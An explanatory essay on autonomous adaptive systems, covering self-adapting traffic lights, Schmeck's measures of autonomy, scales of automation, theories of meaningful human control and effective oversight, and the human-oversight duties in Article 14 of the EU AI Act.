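# Self-explanation and user control in autonomous adaptive systems

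## What is an autonomous adaptive system, and why is it asked to explain itself?

An autonomous adaptive system is a machine or program that changes its own settings, structure or behaviour while it runs, without a person ordering each change. Some traffic lights retime themselves as traffic changes, some data centres recover from their own faults, and AI agents revise their plans as they work through a task. Engineers build such systems because nobody can foresee every situation a system will meet and decide the right response in advance. Users therefore stop making the detailed decisions. Since the early 2000s, some engineering researchers have held that the user must keep the final say and that the system must be able to explain what it does. It is not obvious that a system can meet both requirements and still be useful.

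### A traffic light that retimes itself

An ordinary traffic light does not adapt. It repeats a signal plan in which a traffic engineer has fixed the order in which streams of vehicles get a green light, the length of each green and the length of the whole cycle. Many cities keep several plans, for example one for the morning peak and one for the night, and switch between them at set times. This works as long as traffic follows its usual daily pattern. On Sunday 27 June 2010, Germany played England in the football World Cup, and traffic on the Südtangente, an arterial road in Karlsruhe, dropped sharply during the match. A schedule written months earlier has no plan for such a drop. Fixed plans also become outdated as traffic changes over the years and no longer matches the engineer's counts.

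Sommer's *Towards a decentralized intelligent traffic management system* describes Organic Traffic Control, a research system that moves this work from engineers to the intersections themselves. Each intersection learns its own signal plans and coordinates with its neighbours, so the network does not depend on one control centre. Work on an earlier system of adaptive lights, Sydney's SCATS, started in 1970.

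The light repeats a cycle called an adaptation loop. Kephart and Chess (2003), in *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, drew the loop as four steps around a shared store of knowledge: monitor, analyse, plan and execute. Engineers abbreviate it to MAPE-K.

Monitoring is the simplest step. Wire loops under the road surface register passing vehicles, and the software counts them for each turning. In the analysis step the software converts the counts into hourly flows and estimates how long vehicles are waiting. The developers averaged over the last ten cycles of the light, since a short window reacts to chance bunches of cars and a long one is slow to pick up a real change. The usual yardstick is the average delay per vehicle:

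average delay = (M₁t₁ + M₂t₂ + … + Mₙtₙ) / (M₁ + M₂ + … + Mₙ)

Here Mᵢ is the number of vehicles per hour in stream i, and tᵢ is their average delay. Suppose a main road carries 600 vehicles an hour that each lose 20 seconds, and a side street carries 200 that each lose 50. The average delay is 27.5 seconds. This is closer to the main road's delay because that road carries more vehicles, and a driver on the side street waits nearly twice as long as the average.

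To plan, the software consults a set of rules, which are the "knowledge" in the loop. Each rule contains a signal plan for a range of traffic flows, a prediction of the delay that plan will cause, and a record of how accurate the prediction has been. If several rules fit the present traffic, the software picks the plan with the best predicted delay, giving more weight to rules with a good record. It then executes the plan by sending the new green times to the light. A few cycles later, it measures the actual delay and corrects the rule's prediction.

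When no rule fits, as on the afternoon of the match, the software uses the plan it made for the most similar traffic, after checking that the plan gives each stream enough green time. Meanwhile, an evolutionary algorithm generates many variants of a signal plan, keeps the best and varies those again. It tests the candidates in a traffic simulator, which keeps most of the bad ones from causing real jams. The best candidate becomes a new rule.

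### Where the user comes in

Organic Traffic Control follows a general design for adaptive systems that Richter, Mnif and colleagues (2006) proposed in *Towards a generic observer/controller architecture for organic computing*. The bottom layer is the working system, here the traffic light and its ordinary control box. The layer above it consists of an observer and a controller. The observer carries out the monitoring and analysis steps, collecting data and condensing it into a description of the situation. The controller compares this description with a goal and changes the working system's settings when the two do not match.

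The user sets the goal and, as Kantert, Tomforde and Müller-Schloer stress in *Addressing Challenges Beyond Classic Control with Organic Computing*, can change it while the system runs. They also point out that keeping the layers separate has a practical benefit, because the working system continues to run, though less well, if the observer and controller fail. A traffic light, for example, would still direct traffic without its upper layer.

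So the engineer now influences the signals by choosing the system's objective. Replacing "minimise delay" with "minimise stops" changes the signal plans at every hour of the day, without the engineer setting any green times. *Organic Computing* (Schmeck, 2008), a talk on the design, describes a second channel through which the user can bypass the controller and change the internal settings directly. The user here is the traffic authority. Drivers are affected by the results but can't change the objective or the settings.

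### Out of the loop, or in charge of it

Two research programmes developed these ideas almost in parallel, and they disagreed about the place of people.

IBM launched autonomic computing in 2001, arguing that corporate computing had grown to tens of millions of lines of code and needed ever more skilled staff to install, configure and tune it. Paul Horn, then IBM's head of research, took the name from the autonomic nervous system, which regulates heart rate and body temperature without conscious attention. Administrators would set high-level objectives and the machines would manage the rest. In their survey of the field, Huebscher and McCann describe its aim as decreasing human involvement.

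Organic computing came out of a German workshop on the future of computer engineering in November 2002, and the German Research Foundation funded a programme on it from 2005 to 2011. It studied large collections of interacting devices, in cars, factories, homes and streets more than in company servers. Such collections can behave in ways that no single device was programmed to. For example, lifts that each respond sensibly to calls can end up travelling in a bunch. Organic computing therefore required "controlled self-organisation", in which the parts arrange themselves but someone can still step in when the overall result is bad. Schmeck admitted that this sounds like a contradiction, because engineers traditionally treated a system as either self-organised or controlled. He argued that the two are independent requirements and that a system needs both, and he proposed two measures of autonomy,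 α and β, to show how they could fit together.

Schmeck wrote that autonomic computing "removes human users from the system control loop", whereas organic computing emphasises interaction with them. This is a little unfair to IBM, because Kephart and Chess left the goals to people. They warned that a self-managing system reduces human error overall but magnifies any error in the goals, and that such errors are hard to trace because a goal acts on the system only indirectly. In the side-street example, an engineer who asks for the lowest average delay and forgets to cap the length of a red light may leave quiet streets waiting at every intersection in the city at once. Kephart and Chess also expected that an overloaded system would sometimes tell its operators what was wrong and offer them alternatives.

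The programmes differ more clearly in how much of the system people were meant to see. One of IBM's conditions for an autonomic system was that it hide its complexity from the user. The 2003 position paper on organic computing listed "self-explaining" as a required property. *08141 Executive Summary* (Bellman, Hinchey and colleagues, 2008), which summarised a research seminar on controlled self-organisation, repeated this requirement.

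### What "self-explaining" means

For years such lists included the word without much detail. Tomforde, Sick and Müller-Schloer (2017) explained it more fully in *Organic Computing in the Spotlight*. They write that the user "must always keep the ultimate control over the system" but takes no part in low-level decisions. Because the system has some freedom in those decisions, it must be able to "reason about them upon request", and it must ask for help. "Reason about" is loose wording that makes sense here only as "give reasons for", since someone is waiting for an answer.

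Users need explanations to control an autonomous adaptive system effectively. An engineer who writes a traffic signal plan knows why the green on the main road lasts 40 seconds. When the engineer only sets a goal and the system chooses the timing, the engineer cannot tell without an explanation whether that timing is sound or results from a faulty detector or a badly chosen goal, and so can only guess when to overrule the system. The definition assumes that the user has some means of acting on the explanation.

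A system asks for help, by contrast, when it lacks something only the user can supply. Tomforde and colleagues say this often happens when a system has to pursue several objectives at once. In a simulated network of six organic intersections, for example, coordination only between neighbours reduced stops by 7.6% and travel times by 2.4% compared with no coordination. When a regional component chose which streams would get a run of green lights, stops fell by 15.7% but travel times rose by 0.6%. Fewer stops reduce fuel use and air pollution, while shorter trips save time. Which result is better depends on what the city wants, and a person has to specify that because traffic data can't settle it.

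Despite the demand for self-explanation, the vast majority of systems still cannot explain themselves, according to *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde, 2026). The paper traces the term "self-explainability" to organic computing and offers a fuller definition and a scale of levels.

### The difficulty

Adaptation is useful because engineers don't have to specify each decision. The light copes with the football match without an engineer having thought of it, but this also means that nobody can say beforehand what the light will do. Kantert and colleagues acknowledge that a system that learns its responses while it runs has no fixed control law, and that nobody can prove it will behave well. They argue that such systems nonetheless work well in changing environments, which is weaker evidence than engineers of safety equipment are used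 to.

Much of the surprising behaviour has causes outside the system. In one of their examples, music in a smart home follows people from room to room. Somebody adds a new type of sensor, the old controller misreads its signals, and the cat sets off the loudspeakers. Each device works as its maker intended, but the makers could not have tested them together, since one may not have existed when the other went on sale.

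One reply is that users do not need to predict the details. A traffic authority can know that delays will stay within tolerable bounds without knowing which plan will be running at five o'clock. Tomforde and colleagues make a similar case for the whole field. They promise only that an organic system returns to acceptable performance faster than a conventional one after a disturbance, not that it performs better in general. Such assurances are usually enough, but they fail when the result looks wrong or when the bounds leave out something people care about, and people then ask why.

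### From traffic lights to AI agents

Today's most widely used autonomous adaptive systems are AI agents. An agent is a program in which a large language model, a neural network trained on huge amounts of text, chooses an action, carries it out through software tools, reads the result and chooses again. In terms of the adaptation loop, the agent reads files and error messages, works out what they mean for the task, writes down a next step and runs it, with its notes and the session record serving as the knowledge. The agent adapts by changing its plan, while the network usually stays fixed during the work.

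The traffic light is easier to control than an agent with access to a computer because it has a closed set of actions. It can lengthen or shorten green phases within fixed limits, and a safety interval clears the intersection before the right of way changes, so the worst it can do is cause a jam. The agent can delete files, send messages, or write and run a new program, so nobody can list its possible actions in advance, let alone check them all.

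The goals also differ. Two engineers who measure average delay will agree on it, but an agent's user writes something like "tidy up this folder", and the agent has to decide what counts as tidy and whether old drafts are rubbish. The error in the goal that worried Kephart and Chess can now be an ordinary ambiguity in the user's request. Explanation is also harder, because a language model contains billions of numerical weights and no list of rules like the one in the traffic light's memory. Each of those rules, with its range of flows and predicted delay, is already close to a reason that an engineer could read.

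How much control a person has depends on whether they are *in the loop* or *on the loop*. The system cannot carry out an action until a person in the loop approves it. A person on the loop watches the system act by itself and may intervene. Kephart and Chess did not use these terms, but they expected a similar gradual shift, from systems that gather information, to systems that advise, to systems that people trust to act on lower-level decisions. The organic computing user is mostly on the loop, and enters the loop when the system requests help.

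Approval in the loop is probably safer for rare decisions, but frequent decisions leave a person too little time to review each one. If each of 100 intersections proposed a new signal plan every ten minutes, an engineer would face 600 approval requests an hour, or one every six seconds, and would have no time to understand any of them. Users of AI agents face the same choice. A permission prompt, which asks the user to approve a specific action before the agent takes it, puts the user in the loop for that action. A setting that lets the agent run commands freely puts the user on the loop, but only if the user is watching.

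## Can a system be highly autonomous and still controllable?

A traffic engineer who watches an adaptive network and almost never intervenes leaves nearly every decision to the machine. The engineer may still have full control if control means being able to make the decisions rather than actually making them. Schmeck distinguishes these two meanings with two measures of autonomy, α for what the user could change and β for what the user does change. He defined them in his 2008 talk, and a journal paper by Schmeck and colleagues followed in 2010.

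### What the user could change

The calculation of α starts with the working system, here a traffic light without its upper layer. Suppose an intersection has four groups of signals, and each group's green phase can have any of 32 durations. The light then has 32⁴, or 1,048,576, possible settings. Schmeck defines the internal variability, Vᵢ, as the logarithm of this number. In base two, Vᵢ is 20 bits, five for each group.

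The external variability, Vₑ, is the logarithm of the number of configurations that the user can choose from outside. An engineer who can only select one of 16 goals, such as the least delay, the fewest stops or some mixture of them, has 4 bits. The static degree of autonomy is the share that remains with the system:

α = (Vᵢ − Vₑ) / Vᵢ = (20 − 4) / 20 = 0.8

Schmeck assumed that Vₑ would normally be smaller than Vᵢ, because the upper layer spares the user the details. When the user has no choice, Vₑ is zero and α reaches its maximum of 1. Schmeck considered this undesirable because nobody could control such a system from outside. Tomforde and colleagues agreed, and also rejected zero autonomy.

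If the engineer can set the green times directly as well as choose the goals, any of the 16 goals can be combined with any of the 1,048,576 settings, so Vₑ is 24 bits and α is −0.2. Schmeck noted explicitly that α, the degree of autonomy, can fall below zero. A negative value means that the user has more options to choose from than the light has settings. The light may still behave exactly as before, retiming itself all day.

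The value of α also depends on who the user is. Drivers can't change any settings, so for them the same light has an α of 1. Other measures of autonomy don't consider the user. *Autonomy* (2008), a proposal from outside engineering, starts from how much we can learn about a system's next state from its present state once we know the history of its environment. An ordinary light on a fixed timer could score well on that measure because traffic doesn't affect it. Schmeck's approach is more useful for the question of control.

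### What the user does change

While α stays the same whether the engineer is at work or asleep, the dynamic degree of autonomy, β, depends on what happens over a period. Here vᵢ(t) is the number of bits in the system's own control action at time t, and vₑ(t) is the number in the user's:

β = ∫ (vᵢ − vₑ) dt / ∫ vᵢ dt

When changes come one at a time, the integrals are sums. Suppose the controller changes the signal plan 1,000 times, at 20 bits a change, and the engineer steps in twice to set all four greens by hand. The controller accounts for 20,000 bits and the engineer for 40, so β is (20,000 − 40) / 20,000 = 0.998.

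Under Schmeck's definition, a self-organising system allows controlled self-organisation if its static degree of self-organisation is small and its dynamic degree is high. The talk has no separate formulas for these degrees, but α and β are its static and dynamic measures, so the definition presumably means a low α and a high β. The user of such a system could control nearly everything but rarely does. The intersection with full manual access easily meets this definition, with an α of −0.2 and a β of 0.998.

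This removes the apparent contradiction between self-organisation and control, but a low α becomes awkward as systems grow. Fifty such intersections have 1,000 bits of settings in total. If the engineer chooses one goal for the whole network, α is 0.996. Choosing a separate goal for each intersection lowers α to 0.8, and only direct access to the green times takes it below zero. The engineer then has to handle 1,200 bits, which is the work adaptive systems were supposed to remove. A designer can hide the manual settings until someone needs them, but their value then depends on whether anyone can use them at that point.

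### What the bits leave out

Both measures give every bit the same weight. A switch that turns off the adaptive layer and restores a safe fixed plan is perhaps the most important control an engineer could have, but it adds only one bit to the 4 bits of goals and lowers α from 0.8 to 0.75. Adding sixteen goals that hardly differ from the existing ones would lower α by the same amount. The weighting is even odder in β, where changing the goal counts as 4 bits although it affects every signal plan from then on, while setting one plan by hand counts as 20 bits although it may last only a few minutes. If the engineer's two interventions had been changes of goal, β would have risen to 0.9996, as if the engineer had done less.

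The numbers also depend on the size of the steps between settings. If the greens can vary in half-second steps over the same range, each group has 64 possible lengths and Vᵢ rises to 24 bits. α is then 0.83, even though the engineer still has the same 16 goals to choose from. *To Adapt or Not to Adapt* (Tomforde and Goller, 2020) lists independence from such a fixed encoding in bits as an advantage of its own measure, which compares a system's behaviour in different periods.

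A more serious weakness is that α does not account for what the user knows. An engineer with direct access to a million settings still has to find a good one. In Organic Traffic Control, a light must run each plan for at least two full cycles, both for safety and so that the controller can evaluate the result. With one-minute cycles, trying all million settings once would take about four years. The engineer therefore needs a reason to pick one setting over another, which the number of available settings does not provide.

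Timing also matters, but β counts an override that takes effect after the jam has formed as much as one that prevents it. The engineer also has to notice that something is wrong. A β of 0.998 can describe a system that needed two corrections and got both, or one that needed fifty and got two because nobody was watching. The engineer has useful control only in the first case. Experiments are needed to determine whether people stay alert and practised when they rarely intervene.

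Schmeck's description of a controllable system required that someone outside could both observe its essential parameters and act on them. His formulas are narrower, because neither α nor β has a term for observation, and explanation helps with observation. An engineer with 16 goals and a clear explanation of why the side street is waiting is probably in a better position than one who has every setting but no explanation.

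The measures also don't show whether an intervention can still repair the damage. Elsewhere in the talk, Schmeck described a set of acceptable states, defined by the user's criteria and surrounded by a "survival space" of states from which control actions can lead back to acceptable ones. Beyond that is a "dead zone" of defects that nobody can repair. A traffic jam is in the survival space, because a better plan will eventually clear it. If an AI agent deletes the only copy of a file, the user may have complete control over the agent's next action and still not get the file back. A fuller measure of control would have to include how often a system gets close to the dead zone and how much warning the user has.

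Schmeck did not present the matter as settled. His list of open research questions included whether "control by objectives" works at all.

### One scale from manual to automatic

Engineers graded automation long before organic computing, mostly on a single scale. The best-known scale comes from Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank's 1978 report on undersea robots. Its usual version has ten levels. At the bottom, the computer offers no help. In the middle, it suggests an action and carries it out if the person approves. One level higher, it gives the person a limited time to veto the action. At the next three levels, the computer acts by itself, and the levels differ only in whether it informs the person afterwards in every case, only if asked, or only if it decides to. At the top, it ignores the person altogether.

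The scale of automation levels is a convenient way to describe who decides, but it combines how much a system does on its own with how much it reports, which designers can choose separately. A system moves up the scale by reporting less, even if it does nothing more, so more automation goes with less explanation by definition. An organic traffic light that gives reasons when asked would sit two levels below the top, although its engineer can change the goal or the green times at any moment.

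In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens revised the scheme to grade four functions separately: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. A hospital monitor might collect and analyse data automatically but leave the decision to a doctor. *INSYTE* (Porter, Calinescu and colleagues, 2025) classes this as a multidimensional framework, unlike the many schemes that assign a system one overall level. Within each function, though, the person's role still shrinks as automation increases.

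Porter and colleagues collect practical complaints about rating a system's autonomy with a single level. A Level 3 car under one widely used standard has a person ready to take over, while a Level 3 ship under a maritime scheme does not. Carmakers have invented labels such as "Level 2+" and "Level 2++" to avoid the uncertain rules around Level 3. A low level can also make a system look safer than it is, because the level may not reflect how fast the surroundings change or how loosely the developers specified the task, so a "low-autonomy" system may still be very hard to supervise.

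### Control and automation as separate dimensions

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, rejected the single scale more directly. In work published from 2020, he drew a chart with human control on one axis and computer automation on the other, so that a design can be high on both. His examples include the digital camera, which sets the focus and exposure automatically while the photographer frames the picture, chooses the moment and can change the settings. A piano gives the player much control and has little automation, while an airbag is the reverse because it has to open before anyone could decide to open it.

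Shneiderman's preferred corner of the chart resembles controlled self-organisation, with low α corresponding to high human control and high β to high automation. But he arrived at it from the design of tools, and the photographer in his example acts on every picture and keeps the decisions that matter most to the result, rather than taking over only occasionally. If contributions were counted in bits, the camera's constant small adjustments would far outweigh the photographer's decisions.

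A defender of the single scale can rightly reply that autonomy and control trade off within any one decision. Either the camera or the photographer chose the shutter speed, and either the controller or the engineer set the length of the green on the main road. This limits what a second axis can achieve. A design can be high on both axes only because people and machines can divide a task's many decisions between them, or because the person can later reverse the machine's decisions. When a task consists of one fast decision, as with the airbag, there is little to divide and no chance to reverse it. Shneiderman's chart also has no units, so designers who disagree about where a product belongs on it cannot settle the question by calculation.

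The INSYTE framework is meant to be more exact without going back to a single number. It rates a system from 0 to 5 on eight dimensions, including how far the system adapts and how quickly its surroundings change. Two others rate its independence from human intervention and from human oversight.

| Level | Independence from intervention | Independence from oversight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | A person must intervene continuously for the system to work at all | Someone monitors it continuously |
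| 1 | It needs frequent intervention, or only informs a person's decision | Someone checks it regularly while it runs |
| 2 | It needs occasional intervention to work at its best, or directs a person's decision | Someone checks it in exceptional cases, usually when the system prompts them |
| 3 | It needs minimal intervention, and only in long operation | Someone assesses it after each mission |
| 4 | It needs only occasional intervention, even in long operation | Someone audits it regularly afterwards |
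| 5 | It needs no intervention in any intended use | Someone audits it only after an accident or incident |

Porter and colleagues separate intervention from monitoring because a system that seldom needs intervention may still need frequent monitoring, for example because the law requires it. A person overseeing such a system is on the loop. When a system seldom needs either, nobody is on the loop in practice, since the people responsible read the logs afterwards, if at all. The distinction accounts for observation, which α and β leave out.

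The intervention scale does not replace α, however, because it grades how much help a system needs, and a system that needs none may or may not let a person interfere. An intersection at level 5 could have a full set of manual controls or a locked cabinet. Someone assessing control would want to know how much intervention the system needs, how much power people have to intervene, how much they use that power, and how closely anyone is watching. INSYTE's levels are better used as a checklist than as measurements, because its trial with sixteen researchers and practitioners mainly tested whether it was usable and useful.

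### When a system adapts too much

Controlled self-organisation calls for a high β, which suggests that the more a system does by itself the better, as long as the user can step in. This is a doubtful target because β can rise with the number of changes the controller makes, whether or not they help. With two manual settings of the green times, β is 0.998 if the controller makes 1,000 changes but 0.8 if it makes ten. A traffic light could therefore gain autonomy without improving anything by switching back and forth between two almost equally good plans. If it kept one good plan all night, β would be undefined for that night because the formula would divide by zero.

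Tomforde and Goller argue that adaptation has drawbacks. Each change can make the system less stable and set off changes in neighbouring systems. When people use the system directly, frequent changes also make it harder to understand and may reduce acceptance. Most designs nevertheless adapt whenever conditions change, regardless of how many changes they have already made. Tomforde and Goller want the degree of adaptation to depend on the situation, and they propose a way to measure how much a system is adapting. Their follow-up, *On the stability of (self-)adaptive behaviour in continuously changing environments*, deals with stability, including cases in which constant reconfiguration makes the whole system oscillate.

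The method records the settings of all the controllers during a period and estimates how often each combination occurs. It then compares this distribution, p, with a distribution q from a reference period:

D(p, q) = ½ [ ∫ p ln(p/q) dx + ∫ q ln(q/p) dx ]

The result is zero when both periods show the same mix of settings and grows as the mixes diverge. A system that switches repeatedly between two familiar plans scores lower than one that moves through many different plans. A simple count of changes would not show this difference.

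Tomforde and Goller tried this on a simulation of the streets around a stadium in Hannover. They compared an event day with normal traffic in half-hour periods. The value was 327 in the first half hour and rose to 829 by the end of the third hour. In the next half hour, as the spectators drove away, it jumped to 5,914, then fell back to 877. The city's real signal plans, run in the same simulation, had a value of zero except in the period when they switched from arriving to departing traffic. The adaptive lights also cut the average delay sharply.

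So the largest burst of adaptation came when it was most justified, because the traffic had reversed direction. The measure detects change but doesn't show whether the change was sensible. Its values also have no natural scale, and Tomforde and Goller warn that they can be used to rank systems but not to conclude that one adapts twice as much as another. The claim about acceptance is the weakest part of the case. It is plausible that people dislike a system that keeps changing, but Tomforde and Goller argue this without testing it on users.

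Tomforde and Goller also suggest using the measure to decide when a system should explain itself. Unusually strong adaptation is likely to puzzle people, so the system could look for the cause and report it without being asked. In the Hannover simulation, an alarm based only on the size of the change would have gone off as the stadium emptied, when the engineer could have guessed the reason. An explanation might have been much more necessary at a single intersection with a faulty detector, even if its plans had changed much less.

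## What makes human oversight meaningful?

Schmeck's α counts a stop button as one more option, even if the user lacks the knowledge or time to use it. Philosophers, engineers and lawmakers have looked for standards that separate a real human role from a formality. Much of this work uses the phrase "meaningful human control", which comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. Many diplomats and campaigners in that debate agreed that people should stay in control of lethal force, and so remain morally responsible for it, but they had no detailed account of what a designer would have to build.

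### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) aims to explain what makes human control meaningful. It argues that being in the loop is not enough, since a person there may have no influence over the most important parts of the process, or may just press a button whenever a light comes on. Even a person with real influence may not understand what the machine can do.

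Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt a theory of responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. The theory holds that people are responsible for an action if it comes from a way of deciding that is their own and responds to reasons. Someone with agoraphobia may see a good reason to go outside and help a person in danger, but be unable to act on it because of the phobia. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous system as part of the way people decide, and they derive two necessary conditions for meaningful control.

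*Tracking* means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. It must also do so if circumstances were different, a requirement Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. If a commander wants to spare children, a weapon system has to detect children when they are there, report none when they are not, and change its behaviour accordingly. A good record does not prove that a system can do this. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite an image classifier that would have called a husky in the snow a wolf, because it told the two apart by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of its wolf pictures.

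*Tracing* means that the system's conduct leads back to at least one person who designs, deploys or uses it. That person must be able to understand the system's capabilities and possible effects, and that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. The name comes from cases such as drunk driving, where the driver may be incapable of responsible action at the moment of the crash, but we trace responsibility back to the decision to drink.

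Tracking does not require anyone to operate the system. An adaptive traffic light can respond to the city's reasons for wanting short delays even when nobody is supervising it. But if the engineer forgot to cap the length of a red light, the system fails to respond to the interests of drivers on the side street, even if someone is watching the average delay. The relevant reasons may belong to people far from the machine. A self-driving car should follow the traffic rules that lawmakers set, and perhaps not its owner's reading of them. Designers can also improve tracking by changing the system's surroundings, for example by giving automated cars separate lanes if they cannot deal safely with cyclists.

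Whether a system meets the tracking condition depends on whose reasons count as relevant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think that current autonomous weapons fail the condition because they cannot follow the reasoning that the laws of war require. Yet they also hold that a commander who knowingly uses such a weapon for an unlawful attack has it under meaningful control, since it serves the commander's own bad reasons. They accept that meaningful control does not make a system good, but an engineer still needs someone to settle whose reasons count before testing a system against the condition.

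### A stop button without time or knowledge

Suppose a robot arm works beside people in a warehouse, and an operator sits at a screen with a stop button. The arm can hit a worker within half a second, but the operator needs at least a second to notice the danger and press the button. Nobody has explained to the operator which objects the robot's cameras tend to miss.

Whether this arrangement meets the tracking condition depends almost entirely on the robot. If it reliably stops for people, whatever they are wearing, it responds to the reason that matters and the operator adds nothing. If it has learned to stop only for reflective vests, it has made the same kind of mistake as the wolf classifier, and the operator is too slow to correct it. If the arm moved more slowly, the operator could catch some of these mistakes, and the two together might meet the condition.

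The operator cannot satisfy the tracing condition because they do not understand the robot. Someone else, such as an engineer, might satisfy it if they know that the robot overlooks people without vests and accept responsibility for any injuries. But the engineer may assume that the operator will deal with such cases, while the operator accepts responsibility but overestimates the robot. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe this situation with programmers and military commanders, and conclude that nobody meets the condition even though nobody intends harm. A stop button probably makes this situation more likely because it lets the engineer rely on the operator to step in.

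Responsibility can also arise before the emergency. Airline pilots normally defer to the collision-avoidance system when there is no time to think, so van den Hoven argues that they must check beforehand that it will let them do what they ought to do. Designers have a duty to make such checks possible. By the same reasoning, the warehouse operator may be at fault for not asking what the robot can miss, but only if someone could have answered the question.

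People seem to notice when an oversight role gives them no meaningful choice. In an experiment on overseeing a drone, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without such a choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a crash. These findings describe how participants felt, which may differ from what they knew or could have done.

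### Four conditions for an effective overseer

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns et al., 2024) examines the individual overseer rather than the whole chain of people behind a system. It treats reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight and identifies four things an overseer must have to achieve it.

| Condition | What the overseer needs | How it can fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
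| Causal power | An action that really changes the system or its effects | The stop button is broken, or others ignore the overseer's objections by default |
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge of the situation, the risks and the available actions | A warning leaves only a few seconds to work out what is wrong |
| Self-control | The ability to choose an action and carry it out | The overseer is exhausted, or the work is so dull that attention drifts |
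| Fitting intentions | The will to reduce risks while giving other interests their due | A racist overseer of university admissions overrides fair rankings |

Sterz and colleagues argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible. An effective overseer is therefore a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. The conditions come in degrees. Sterz and colleagues leave open how much of each is enough, because a factory robot and a tool for ranking applicants need different kinds of supervision.

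The warehouse operator lacks epistemic access and arguably also causal power, because there is so little time. The commander who plans an unlawful attack can meet both the tracking and tracing conditions, but would fail the condition on intentions if their job as an overseer were to prevent such attacks. The two accounts also differ about the traffic light at night. It may be under meaningful human control because its designers understand it and answer for it, but it has no effective overseer until someone comes to work.

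### What an explanation can supply

Sterz and colleagues list design features and working conditions that usually help or hinder each of the four conditions. They include making a system more understandable only under epistemic access. The engineer can learn from an explanation that a faulty detector is keeping the side street at red, but the explanation doesn't provide a manual override, keep a tired engineer awake or make a careless one more conscientious.

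Self-explanation gives overseers only part of the knowledge they need. They need to know what the system is doing and why, but also how they could intervene, what would happen if they did, and which result would be best. For example, a traffic engineer who knows why the system chose the current signal plan would still need a what-if analysis to learn how a different plan would affect the next intersection. The engineer would also have to decide whether bus passengers or drivers should wait, which is partly a question of values.

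*Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming* (Verhagen, 2026) reports that in morally sensitive situations, people took on more moral responsibility when artificial agents explained the potential consequences. Explanations may therefore influence how people see their role as well as what they know. This bears on the part of tracing that concerns awareness of one's own responsibility, but it helps only if the person can act. An explanation that makes the warehouse operator feel more responsible, without slowing the arm, makes the operator's position worse.

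Overseers' intentions depend more on the job. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on co-design workshops, accepts that designers may not be able to stop people with conflicting interests from overseeing badly, but suggests that satisfying work makes good intentions more likely. Sterz and colleagues warn that overseers who have to file a report every time they overrule a system may let bad decisions through to avoid justifying themselves.

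### From conditions to requirements and scores

Tracking and tracing are too abstract for engineers to implement directly. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) surveys attempts to make them usable and finds that interpretations of them have diverged.

In the military field, Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini proposed three ways of restricting a weapon. A person can confine it to set operating limits, control every critical event directly, or monitor it constantly and step in when necessary. They later turned these options into if-then rules, in which the mission, the place and the way the weapon works determine what a person has to do. A designer can implement such rules, but someone still has to decide which situations call for which kind of control.

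In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio develop tracking further for cars that can switch between human and automated driving. Their work led to a "proximity scale", which arranges human reasons by their distance from the system's behaviour. A driver's reasons for braking now are closer to that behaviour than society's reasons for wanting safe roads. The scale helps designers identify whose reasons a car should respond to, but it does not determine which should take priority when the driver is in a hurry and the law requires slowing down.

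In 2024, Calvert and colleagues developed a "cascade" model that scores tracing. It divides automated driving into the driver, the vehicle and the traffic environment, and evaluates how far each person involved can exert meaningful control. Verhagen used expert knowledge to develop a method for teams of people and artificial agents. The method combines objective and subjective indicators of traceability and asks people for the reasons behind the results. Using it, Verhagen found that people preferred more involvement to greater autonomy for the agent. This finding does not show whether the extra involvement leads to better decisions.

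Both scoring methods concentrate on tracing. Tracking is probably harder to score from ordinary operation because it concerns situations that may not have arisen yet. An engineer could test it in a simulator by changing one fact or one goal at a time and checking whether the system responds as it should. The robot that recognises vests would fail this test only if someone thought to include a worker without a vest.

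### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Providers, who develop the systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and oversight measures must suit the risks, the system's level of autonomy and its context. The provider can build measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

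The adopted text, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, requires providers to enable overseers to do several things, as appropriate and proportionate. Overseers must be able to:

- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected behaviour;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
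- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure.

A separate article requires deployers to give the job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Article 14 generally does not require a person to approve each decision, so an overseer can be on the loop. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, where nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The law allows exceptions to this rule in areas such as policing and border control. Overseers must be able to interpret the system's output, but Article 14 does not require the system to explain itself, and training, documentation or a separate tool might be enough.

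Sterz and colleagues find that the list covers causal power, epistemic access and self-control but barely addresses intentions, which the Act deals with mainly through penalties. They also criticise the list as uneven, because it names a stop button but leaves "understanding" vague, and mentions the system's output but not its input. In the warehouse, for example, the button might satisfy the last item on the list, but the operator could hardly oversee the robot effectively. Courts would have to decide how much weight to give the general requirement of effective oversight.

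The AI Act's duty on automation bias is particularly weak, because being aware of a bias does not remove it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* also argues that the duty is hard to enforce and that the Act, by focusing on providers, neglects design and context as causes of the bias.

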